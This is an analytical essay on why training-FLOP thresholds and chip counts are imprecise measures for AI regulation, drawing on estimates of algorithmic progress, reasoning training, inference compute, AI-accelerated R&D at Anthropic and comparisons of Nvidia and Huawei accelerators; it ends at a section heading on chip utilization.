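The figure of roughly 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The pretraining compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this with an older result for image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score on the ImageNet test halved every nine months. The two rates are close, but both describe a period before reasoning models, and perplexity doesn't measure gains made after pretraining.

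In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues held their capability score fixed instead of perplexity. They took the slope k from the Llama families and, for each model with a known training FLOP, calculated

> b = capability − k × ln(FLOP)

so b is whatever remains once compute has had its due. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by the average slope of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives e^1.77, or about 6× less FLOP each year for the same capability.

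The range around that 6× is 1× to 50×, in large part because k is uncertain. A low slope raises the estimate in two ways. It credits less of the past improvement to compute, which raises the growth in b, and b is then divided by a smaller number. The Llama 2 slope gives 4× a year, with an interval of 1× to 10×, and the Llama 3.1 slope gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to drop it. They also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, and got 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. The two groups may improve at different rates, because the most capable model at a given date may be a wasteful one with a very large budget.

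One can also skip the slope, list the models that set a new low for training FLOP at a given score, and measure how fast that low falls. This can be done at each level of the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten widely used benchmarks. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate of decline across levels is 16× a year, and an average that gives more weight to levels with better data is 57× a year.

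These catch-up figures are uncertain. Estimates for single capability levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, and some levels rest on two models. Critics pointed out that the starting point is often a model like xAI's Grok 3, whose developer used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the weighted figure to 44× and leaves the median at 16×, so the result doesn't depend on those two. Missing models are a bigger problem, because if OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, the true decline in compute needed from that point is slower. Nobody outside OpenAI knows o1's training FLOP. Newer developers may also tune harder to the benchmarks. The person who made the calculation settled on 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. One critic estimated about 13× when forecasting a year ahead for a high score.

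There is good evidence that g varies with the scale of training, though all of these estimates treat it as constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained historical architectures with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to frontier budgets. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for an efficiency gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of about 2.6.

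A scale-dependent improvement saves proportionally more compute in a bigger run. Suppose a new architecture cuts the required compute by a factor of C^0.1, where C is the training FLOP. The saving is 100× at 10^20 FLOP and about 400× at 10^26. The full gain in Gundlach's study averages about 2.2× a year over eleven years, while the scale-independent part is 9% a year. A developer limited to small runs would have seen a gain closer to 9%. For the same reason, a FLOP threshold set near the frontier should go out of date faster than one set far below it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that methods could raise k as well as b, but they had too little data to test for it.

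| What stays fixed | Fall in required compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, language models 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| ImageNet accuracy, image models | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Retrained architectures 2012–2023, all gains | 2.2× | not available |
| Retrained architectures 2012–2023, scale-independent gains only | 1.09× | not available |
| Capability score, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
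| Capability score, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| Intelligence Index level, cheapest model to reach it, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–30,000× across levels |

The figures for benchmarks are higher than those for perplexity partly because benchmarks reflect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The catch-up figures are higher still because followers, unlike leaders, know that the goal is attainable, can often read how someone reached it, and can train on text from a stronger model. The catch-up data also come almost entirely from the years when reasoning training spread through the industry, and the gain from that spread may have been a one-time gain.

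### How fast a fixed threshold decays

The spread matters to anyone who sets a legal FLOP threshold. The following table starts with a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today and shows how many FLOP an equally capable model would need later.

| Rate | After one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
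| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 57× | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3× a year, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model while staying under the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in a little over two years. At 6× a year, it would take about 15 months. I would not rely on the two-year column for the catch-up rates, because they were measured on a handful of models during an unusual period and are a poor guide to future rates.

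If a government sets a threshold to keep more developers from gaining an existing ability, the catch-up rate applies, because newcomers can learn from whoever got there first. The slower frontier rates apply if the aim is to limit what the leaders can build. On the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a leader who stays at 10^26 FLOP would still gain about 0.3 capability units a year, or roughly 7 ECI points, which is half the 14 points a year by which the record has recently risen. Their full range corresponds to between 2 and 12 points a year.

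Whitfill and colleagues argue that better methods come from growing experimental compute. If they are right, a cap might also slow the drift, provided it limits experiments as well as final runs. A cap on the size of single runs would still let a developer run thousands of smaller experiments.

### Reinforcement learning against pretraining

The kind of training also matters. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, so a single total described the training well. Reasoning training, which applies reinforcement learning to long attempts at problems, has since made a single total less informative.

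Epoch AI's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI probably built o1 by giving GPT-4o extra reasoning training that used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though it has confirmed neither the starting model nor the amount of compute. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. On Epoch's general trend for GPQA, a tenfold increase in training FLOP adds about 12 points, so 10% more pretraining compute would have added about half a point. Gaining all 29 points through pretraining would have taken roughly 260 times the compute.

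Training accounts for only part of that gain, because o1 also does far more computation before it answers. The effect of training is clearer in R1-Zero, which DeepSeek tested repeatedly during reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% at the start to 71% after 8,000 steps, with about a fifth of the compute that had gone into pretraining the base model.

Reinforcement learning can be so productive per FLOP because pretraining spends its FLOP on predicting every token of ordinary text, and most of those tokens have little to do with solving hard problems. A pretrained model often has the facts and techniques a problem needs but doesn't reliably combine them, and reinforcement learning trains that ability directly. The gain therefore depends on a strong base model, and it is likely to be largest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because training needs a score.

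Reinforcement learning can add capability with little extra total compute only while it is a small share of that total. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Suppose a developer starts with reinforcement learning at 10% of pretraining compute and holds pretraining constant. One tenfold increase, after three to five months, makes the two equal and roughly doubles the total. The next makes reinforcement learning ten times the size of pretraining and multiplies the total by more than five. Reinforcement learning is then most of the total, so it can't grow much faster than the whole training budget. At the 2025 rate, the phase in which it adds little to total compute would last less than a year. Laboratories don't publish the split, so outsiders can't tell how far each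 has moved beyond that phase, or whether a FLOP of reinforcement learning still adds as much capability at the larger scale.

Two models with the same training FLOP can differ widely in capability. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP on pretraining alone gets something like GPT-4o, while one who uses 9 × 10^24 on pretraining and 10^24 on reasoning training gets something closer to o1. Both report the same total, and Epoch's database adds the stages together without weighting them.

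A model's training FLOP total omits some of the compute used to develop it. Generating the synthetic training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of its pretraining budget, an unusually high share. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's executive order on AI did not. Developers also train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and this may require generating millions of responses. Kimi K2's Chinese developer had other models write training environments, including tasks, tools and grading rules. When a weaker model is distilled from a stronger one, its total also leaves out the stronger model's training compute.

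### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 was a very large pretrained model without reasoning training, and outside estimates of its training compute are around 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 probably used less, although OpenAI has published neither figure. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09.

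At the average slope of 0.168, a gap of 0.56 units corresponds to a factor of e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28, in training FLOP. To reach GPT-5's score by scaling up GPT-4.5's recipe, OpenAI would have needed around 6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the largest run on Epoch's list. The lowest and highest slopes give factors of about 100 and 16. Even if GPT-5 had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, a prediction based on training FLOP alone would have missed a gap this large.

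Gradual improvement in methods can't account for the gap. At 6× a year, efficiency would have grown by a factor of 2.2 in the little over five months between the releases. Most of the gap must come from reasoning training and from the reasoning that GPT-5 does in use. A smaller base model suits this approach because reinforcement learning requires an enormous number of attempts, and each attempt takes less compute when the model is small.

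GPT-5's FLOP total might also understate the compute that went into making it. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate training data or work out its methods, some of GPT-4.5's 2 × 10^26 FLOP contributed to GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did.

### Compute at the time of use

Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. Generating one token takes about 2 × N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, compared with 6 × N per token in training. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer, and users or developers can often set how long it reasons.

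Extended reasoning can change a model's measured capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on Artificial Analysis's index with extended reasoning and 41 without it, with the same parameters and training FLOP in both cases.

Developers can trade training compute against inference compute. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts inference compute by about a factor of ten. By the same estimate, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP of training might match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more by letting its model reason ten times longer. The trade probably works only over a limited range, since more reasoning cannot supply facts the model never learned.

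Training FLOP doesn't include the compute a model uses to reason through an answer, which is tiny by comparison. A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. If it reasons ten times longer, it uses 2 × 10^16 FLOP, and it would take 500 million such answers to equal a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Longer reasoning is a serious expense for a business with millions of customers, but someone who wants help with one dangerous project needs very few answers and can afford the longest setting. The cost of inference therefore limits how widely people use an ability much more than it limits whether a determined user can access it.

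Tools can also add capability without further training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 performs much better with access to tools, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes the underlying model far better at programming by connecting it to outside software and data.

Inference also complicates estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If a newer model reaches an old score with a sixteenth of the training FLOP but reasons much longer on every question, part of the saving has only moved from training to inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tracks what it costs to run open-weight models at a fixed score. By Tadepalli's account, it found that the inference compute needed to reach a given GPQA score fell 3.2× a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. The data cover only a few models between April 2024 and November 2025.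 Still, the result is much closer to the old estimate of 3× for pretraining than to the catch-up figures, which suggests that some of the apparent catch-up comes from shifting compute from training to inference.

### Whether AI is speeding up the drift

If AI systems now help to find better methods, drift may be faster than it was in the past. The best evidence is METR's finding that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled. METR's staff examined internal data there between August 12 and October 29, 2026.

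Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public case centers on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's figure that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this figure ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× under other ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when METR includes other laboratories' models.

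The case for a speed-up depends partly on models that the public can't use. METR saw scores for three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. An unusually large training run could explain such a jump, but an outside guess based on Anthropic's overall compute supply puts Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, roughly on the long-run trend in training compute. This fits METR's view that faster growth in training compute did not drive the speed-up, though the guess is too speculative to add much support.

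Infobae reports that METR lists further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

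The cause of the acceleration is more contested than its existence. METR's tentative figure of 80% for AI's share applies to the speed-up as of October 2026, and it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the figure is too high because it neglects the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a model in which

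> software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where labor includes the work that AI does. If labor and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the increase in logarithmic terms. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half.

Tadepalli and METR don't directly contradict each other, because METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, whereas Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments. Anthropic has not published how much its R&D compute grew, so he argues from the company's incentives. If the company added chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, those chips could reasonably count as part of AI's effect. But if Tadepalli is right, restricting R&D compute would slow the improvement in methods, even though a cap on individual training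 runs might not.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. They also mean that someone monitoring Anthropic's chips or training runs could not see how quickly capability per FLOP was rising.

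A modest speedup in capability growth implies a very large gain in efficiency. In the decomposition by Ho and colleagues, capability rises 0.57 units a year, with 0.27 from growing training compute and 0.30 from better methods. If the total rate rises 1.4× while the contribution of compute stays the same, methods must supply about 0.52 units, which means required FLOP falls more than 20× a year instead of 6×. If the total rate doubles, required FLOP falls about 170× a year. These large figures partly reflect the method of conversion, because capability rises so slowly with FLOP at a fixed recipe that any other source of improvement looks enormous when converted into FLOP. The Llama slopes also predate reasoning training and may not describe Anthropic's models. But even the smaller figure would cut the time a threshold takes to decay tenfold from 15 months to about nine.

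Tadepalli's October paper examines whether the drift could keep accelerating without more chips. Tadepalli holds compute and human staff constant and asks when AI progress would sustain itself. This requires AI to take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough to keep them from becoming the bottleneck. The compute needed to run AI must also fall fast enough for a fixed stock of chips to handle the growing number of tasks.

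Tadepalli measures each condition as a return on research effort, which must exceed one for progress to accelerate. The return for efficiency is 1.07, which he gets by dividing efficiency's growth rate of 0.92 log points a year by the 0.86 growth rate of research staff. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. The return on taking over tasks is 3.45, well above one. In 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns exceed one in 49% of cases. He warns against reading that as a probability, since he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.

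The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than all his other inputs together. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. However, his model leaves out experimental compute, the input he and METR disagree about. If researchers can't test new ideas without more chips, the acceleration could stall even where both conditions hold.

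## Chip count: how much one accelerator differs from another

Outsiders can count chips more easily than they can observe training runs, but a count treats chips of very different performance as equal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, about four times as many. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's output would be 26 times Huawei's, at 23 million to 0.88 million. The average Ascend made that year would count as 0.59 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip as 3.9.

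One supplier's mix of chips can also change within months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% on the previous quarter. The computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Broadcom had moved to more powerful chips. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% faster than in the previous quarter, which unit counts alone don't show.

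### Peak rates, number formats and memory

An accelerator's peak rate is the FLOP/s it would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. The rate depends on the number format, which uses 16 bits per number in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and a chip can process more of them per second. The H100 peaks at 989 TFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s) in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. A thousand TFLOPS is one PFLOPS.

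Memory size and memory bandwidth matter almost as much. Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one chip, and bandwidth is how fast the chip can read data from that memory.

| Chip | Peak rate | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 1.98 PFLOPS, FP8 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 1.98 PFLOPS, FP8 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4.5 PFLOPS, FP8 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
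| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 13.5 PFLOPS, FP4 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 or 50 PFLOPS, FP4 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | 4.6 PFLOPS, FP8 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 PFLOPS, FP16 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 PFLOPS, FP8 (2 in FP4) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 PFLOPS, FP8 (2 in FP4) | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

The figures for the H200 and B200, and for the H100's memory, come from Dataku. Google's TPU figures come from Google, and most of the rest come from Epoch AI. Rubin has two rates because Nvidia advertises 50 PFLOPS, while Epoch's comparison with Huawei implies 35. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 in eight-chip servers. It also sells them as the GB200 and GB300, in racks of 72 chips paired with its own CPUs.

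Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s, compared with 0.79 for the 910C before it. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 contains two of about 400 mm². Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process leaves more defects, and a smaller piece is less likely to contain one. So a chip count can mislead even when it includes the year of manufacture.

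The two versions of the 950 use the same computing silicon and have identical FLOP/s, but one reads its memory 2.5 times as fast as the other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the 950PR uses a cheap type of memory that Huawei developed itself. Epoch suspects that it is closer to ordinary low-power memory than to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in other AI chips. China can make HBM only in small quantities.

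### How the conversion works, and where it misleads

Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from the peak rate in FP8:

> H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak FP8 rate of the chip ÷ 1,979 TFLOPS)

A B200 counts as 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.3 H100 equivalents and an Ascend 950 as 0.5. Epoch AI used this unit in its January 2026 count of world capacity to add up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

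The formula doesn't work for the 910C because that chip has no native support for FP8. Epoch instead divides the 910C's FP16 rate by the H100's. In its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 1.07 million of the 1.5 million chips are 950s, which come to about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining 430,000 chips are 910Cs, which must supply the other 340,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.79 each. That corresponds to 780 TFLOPS in FP16.

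This is fair if both chips run in FP16. If the developer uses FP8 on the H100, its peak doubles while the 910C's stays at 780 TFLOPS, so a 910C is worth 0.39 of an H100. The choice of format therefore changes the size of a 910C fleet, measured in H100 equivalents, by a factor of two. In May 2026 the 950PR was the only Chinese-made AI processor that supported FP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Chips from Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese designers would therefore have needed the same workaround.

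Doubling peak FLOPS rarely doubles training speed. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports that by December 2024, H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 reached 54% of their 16-bit peak and 39.5% of their 8-bit (FP8) peak. That is about 534 and 782 TFLOPS, so FP8 was 46% faster even though its peak is twice as high. A regulator who counts training FLOP would also count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, though 8-bit operations are less precise.

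Chip counts can be wrong by the same factor of two if dies are mistaken for packages. Blackwell, the 910C and the 950 each have two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, in one package. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack NVL144, counting dies, then renamed it NVL72, counting packages, without changing the hardware. A report of "100,000 Ascend 910Cs" means 79,000 H100-equivalents if the figure refers to packages and half that if it refers to dies.

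Chips sold under the same name may also run at different speeds. Dataku lists the H100 at 1,513 TFLOPS in FP8, 24% below Epoch's 1,979, probably because its figure is for the slower plug-in card. Huawei's chips vary more. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis article, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Manufacturers usually bin finished chips, which means sorting them by quality and selling the weaker ones as lesser models. Nvidia does this for the computing silicon, but Huawei sorts the memory too and pairs weak memory with weak silicon. Some of the variants may exist only for testing, so it isn't clear how many reach customers.

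### Memory and the links between chips

H100-equivalents leave out memory, which often limits how fast a finished model runs. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte read. In decode, they write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they must reread the model's parameters and the stored results of the earlier text. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

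The 950DT looks much better on memory bandwidth. Its 4 TB/s is 1.2 times the H100's, although it has half the H100's FLOP/s. The 950PR has about half the H100's bandwidth and FLOP/s. Huawei designed it for prefill, where slow memory matters less.

The links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on a single chip. In Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, each chip can send 0.9 TB/s to the others, and all of them can do so at once. Outside the rack, the speed falls to 0.1 TB/s. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The CloudMatrix system it sells now has 384, and a system planned for late 2026 has 8,192.

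Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip for the larger system, but according to Epoch that number probably adds both directions, which would make it 1 TB/s each way, compared with Nvidia's 0.9. This is the rate at which a chip can send data into the shared network. Data for a distant chip may arrive more slowly, because it passes through several switches that other traffic may already be using. Huawei hasn't published figures showing how fast such data arrives, so the benefit of the larger system is hard to judge.

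### Epoch's inference index

In November 2026, Epoch introduced a separate measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* then applied the index to chip sales data.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on long tasks. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request in the modeled workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. The chips therefore read a lot of data from memory but do little new computation.

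On this index one GB300 equals eight H200s. No single specification gives that ratio. The GB300's memory is about twice as large as the H200's and 1.7 times as fast. The GB300's predecessor, the B200, has 2.3 times the H200's peak FP8 throughput. The closest ratio is 6.8, between the B300's peak FP4 throughput and the H200's peak FP8 throughput. This suggests that running in FP4 accounts for a good part of the difference, and that the fast links in the 72-chip rack add to it.

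Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agentic inference capacity of the world's chip stock grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while its peak FP8 capacity grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the peak FLOP/s, so an H100-equivalent of Blackwell provides about 2.7 times as much agentic inference as an H100-equivalent of the other chips in the stock.

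The factor of eight is uncertain because the index is calculated from hardware specifications and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If the H200 falls short by the same share, the ratio of eight still holds. If the H200 comes close to its prediction, the real ratio is nearer four, and a check on one chip doesn't show which is the case.

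The workload also favors certain chips. If Epoch had chosen short prompts with little context, memory would have mattered less and the ratio would probably be closer to the peak FLOP/s ratio. The index can also show smaller gains for new hardware than the specifications do. It rates Rubin at 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, although Rubin's FP4 peak is at least 2.6 times as high and its memory is 2.75 times as fast. A plausible reason is that both chips have 288 GB of memory, and long stored contexts fill it before they use up the available computing power.

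### What tests of Nvidia's chips show

Measurements confirm that the speed ratio between two chips changes with the job. The GB300's FP4 peak is 1.5 times the GB200's, but on four models in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, it was only 1.19 to 1.39 times as fast per chip, according to results in NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*. On the very large DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was up to 2.83 times as fast, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. The GB300's extra memory let one rack hold an efficient arrangement of the model that did not fit in a GB200 rack.

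Even when a chip runs only one model, its speed depends on how many users' requests the operator processes together. Processing more at once raises total output but makes each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis measured a GB200 running the Kimi K2 models at 8,980 tokens per second when each user received 64 tokens per second. At 141 tokens per second per user, total output fell to 733, about a twelfth as much.

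Software has an effect of similar size. On the same GB300 rack, at about the same speed per user, two serving programs produced 1,920 and 9,228 tokens per second per chip. After DeepSeek released its V4 model, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) recorded a hundredfold improvement in 26 days. Gains of that size mostly reflect how badly new software runs a new model at first, so early tests are an unreliable measure of the chips.

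Vendors can choose the workloads that suit them. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim of up to 50 times more output per megawatt than Hopper. In a different test, Nvidia claims up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200. Both are best cases, far above the per-chip figures in Epoch's index.

### Measured speed of Huawei's Ascend

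Independent tests of the Ascend are scarcer. SemiAnalysis lists only Nvidia and AMD chips for its open agentic benchmark of August 2026.

Shan and Patel tested an Ascend 950PR directly, a variant with 28 matrix-arithmetic cores and 128 GiB of memory. They measured how long small programs took to fetch data from memory as they ran more of them at once. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 programs, 182 with 56 and 391 with 64. The jump at 64 fits a chip with 56 cores of the second type, on which the last eight programs had to wait for a free core. They also timed each core's access to many memory addresses, and the cores fell into two groups that matched the two dies. An outsider with access to a chip can therefore find out which variant it is, although these tests measure delays, not how much of the chip's 1 PFLOPS a real model can use.

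The best production figures come from DeepSeek, which runs its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, describes a two-hour snapshot that the company published on December 1, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives the speeds per chip:

| | Ascend 950DT | Compared with a GB200 |
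|---|---|---|
| Decode, before the software work | 2,469 tokens/s | about 11% |
| Decode, after the software work | about 6,800 tokens/s | about 30% |
| Prefill | 26,030 tokens/s | 33% |

The 11% figure is based on the GB200's speed staying the same. TecnoAndroid puts the 950DT's peak FP8 rate at 17% of a GB200's, which would make the GB200 about a third faster than the B200 in the table. The 950DT's rate is 22% of the B200's 4.5 PFLOPS, and its share of the memory bandwidth is 50%.

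Before the software work, the chip did worse than either its FLOP/s or its bandwidth would predict. Afterward, it did better than its FLOP/s would predict but still worse than its bandwidth would. The improvement came from better code and from spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32. Spreading suits V4.1 Flash because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token and whose parts can be placed on different chips.

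These results contradict Epoch's expectation that the Ascend would fall short of its H100-equivalents in use because Huawei's software is less mature. But they cover a single model, which DeepSeek designed with Huawei's hardware in mind, and the company has reasons to present Chinese chips favorably. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that four Huawei 950s equal one GB300, according to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, although the GB300's peak FP4 throughput is 6.75 times the 950's. The 910C fell short of its specification, as DeepSeek's researchers reportedly put it at about 60% of an H100 for inference, while Epoch's conversion implies 79%.

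Inference results don't carry over to training, which depends more on raw arithmetic speed. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and, by Epoch's account, had to return to Nvidia chips even with Huawei engineers on site.

### 100,000 chips of unknown type

A company with 100,000 accelerators has about 227,000 H100-equivalents if they are B200s and about 51,000 if they are Ascend 950DTs. The B200s have 4.5 times the computing rate of the 950DTs, but only twice the memory bandwidth.

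| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, expressed as Blackwell chips | Number |
|---|---|
| By peak FP8 rate | 22,000 |
| By memory bandwidth | 50,000 |
| By DeepSeek's decode speed, before and after the software work | 11,000 and 30,000 |
| By DeepSeek's prefill speed | 33,000 |

A chip count is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know which chips were counted. Depending on which chip in the first table they are, 100,000 units could equal anywhere from 51,000 to nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents, a range of about 17 times. The upper figure assumes Rubin chips whose FP8 rate is half of 35 PFLOPS. Knowing the maker narrows the range much more for Ascends than for Nvidia chips. By Epoch's conversion, 100,000 Ascends from the current generations equal between 51,000 and 79,000 H100s, while 100,000 Nvidia chips equal between 100,000 and nearly 900,000.

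If the inspector also knows the exact chip type, they can estimate the peak rate to within the spread between variants, perhaps 25%. How much work the chips can do for users is still uncertain by a factor of two to four, judging by the gap between peak ratios and Epoch's index for the GB300 and by the index's error on Kimi K3.

Measured performance narrows this further, but only for the model, software and response speed tested. The 950DT result changed by a factor of 2.75 on the same chips, so an old measurement can be a worse guide than the specification.

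The type and number of chips are enough to calculate an upper limit on training compute over a given period. In 90 days, 100,000 B200s can perform at most 3.5 × 10^27 operations in FP8, and 100,000 Ascend 950s at most 7.8 × 10^26. Software improvements cannot raise these limits, but switching to a shorter number format can. A developer who learned to train well in FP4 would double the Ascend's limit, so an inspector has to calculate the limit for the shortest format in which training works.

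## Utilization: from installed chips to training FLOP

A ceiling calculated from a chip count assumes that every chip works at full speed, on one model, without stopping. Real fleets fall far short of this. To get from a known fleet to the training FLOP of one model, the first identity needs more terms:

> Training FLOP = installed chips × peak FLOP/s × period × share of chips in use × allocation × productive share × utilization

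The period might be a year. Allocation is the share of the working chips' time that goes to the run, and the productive share is the share of the run's time not lost to failures. The last four terms are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply together.

### Why chips wait

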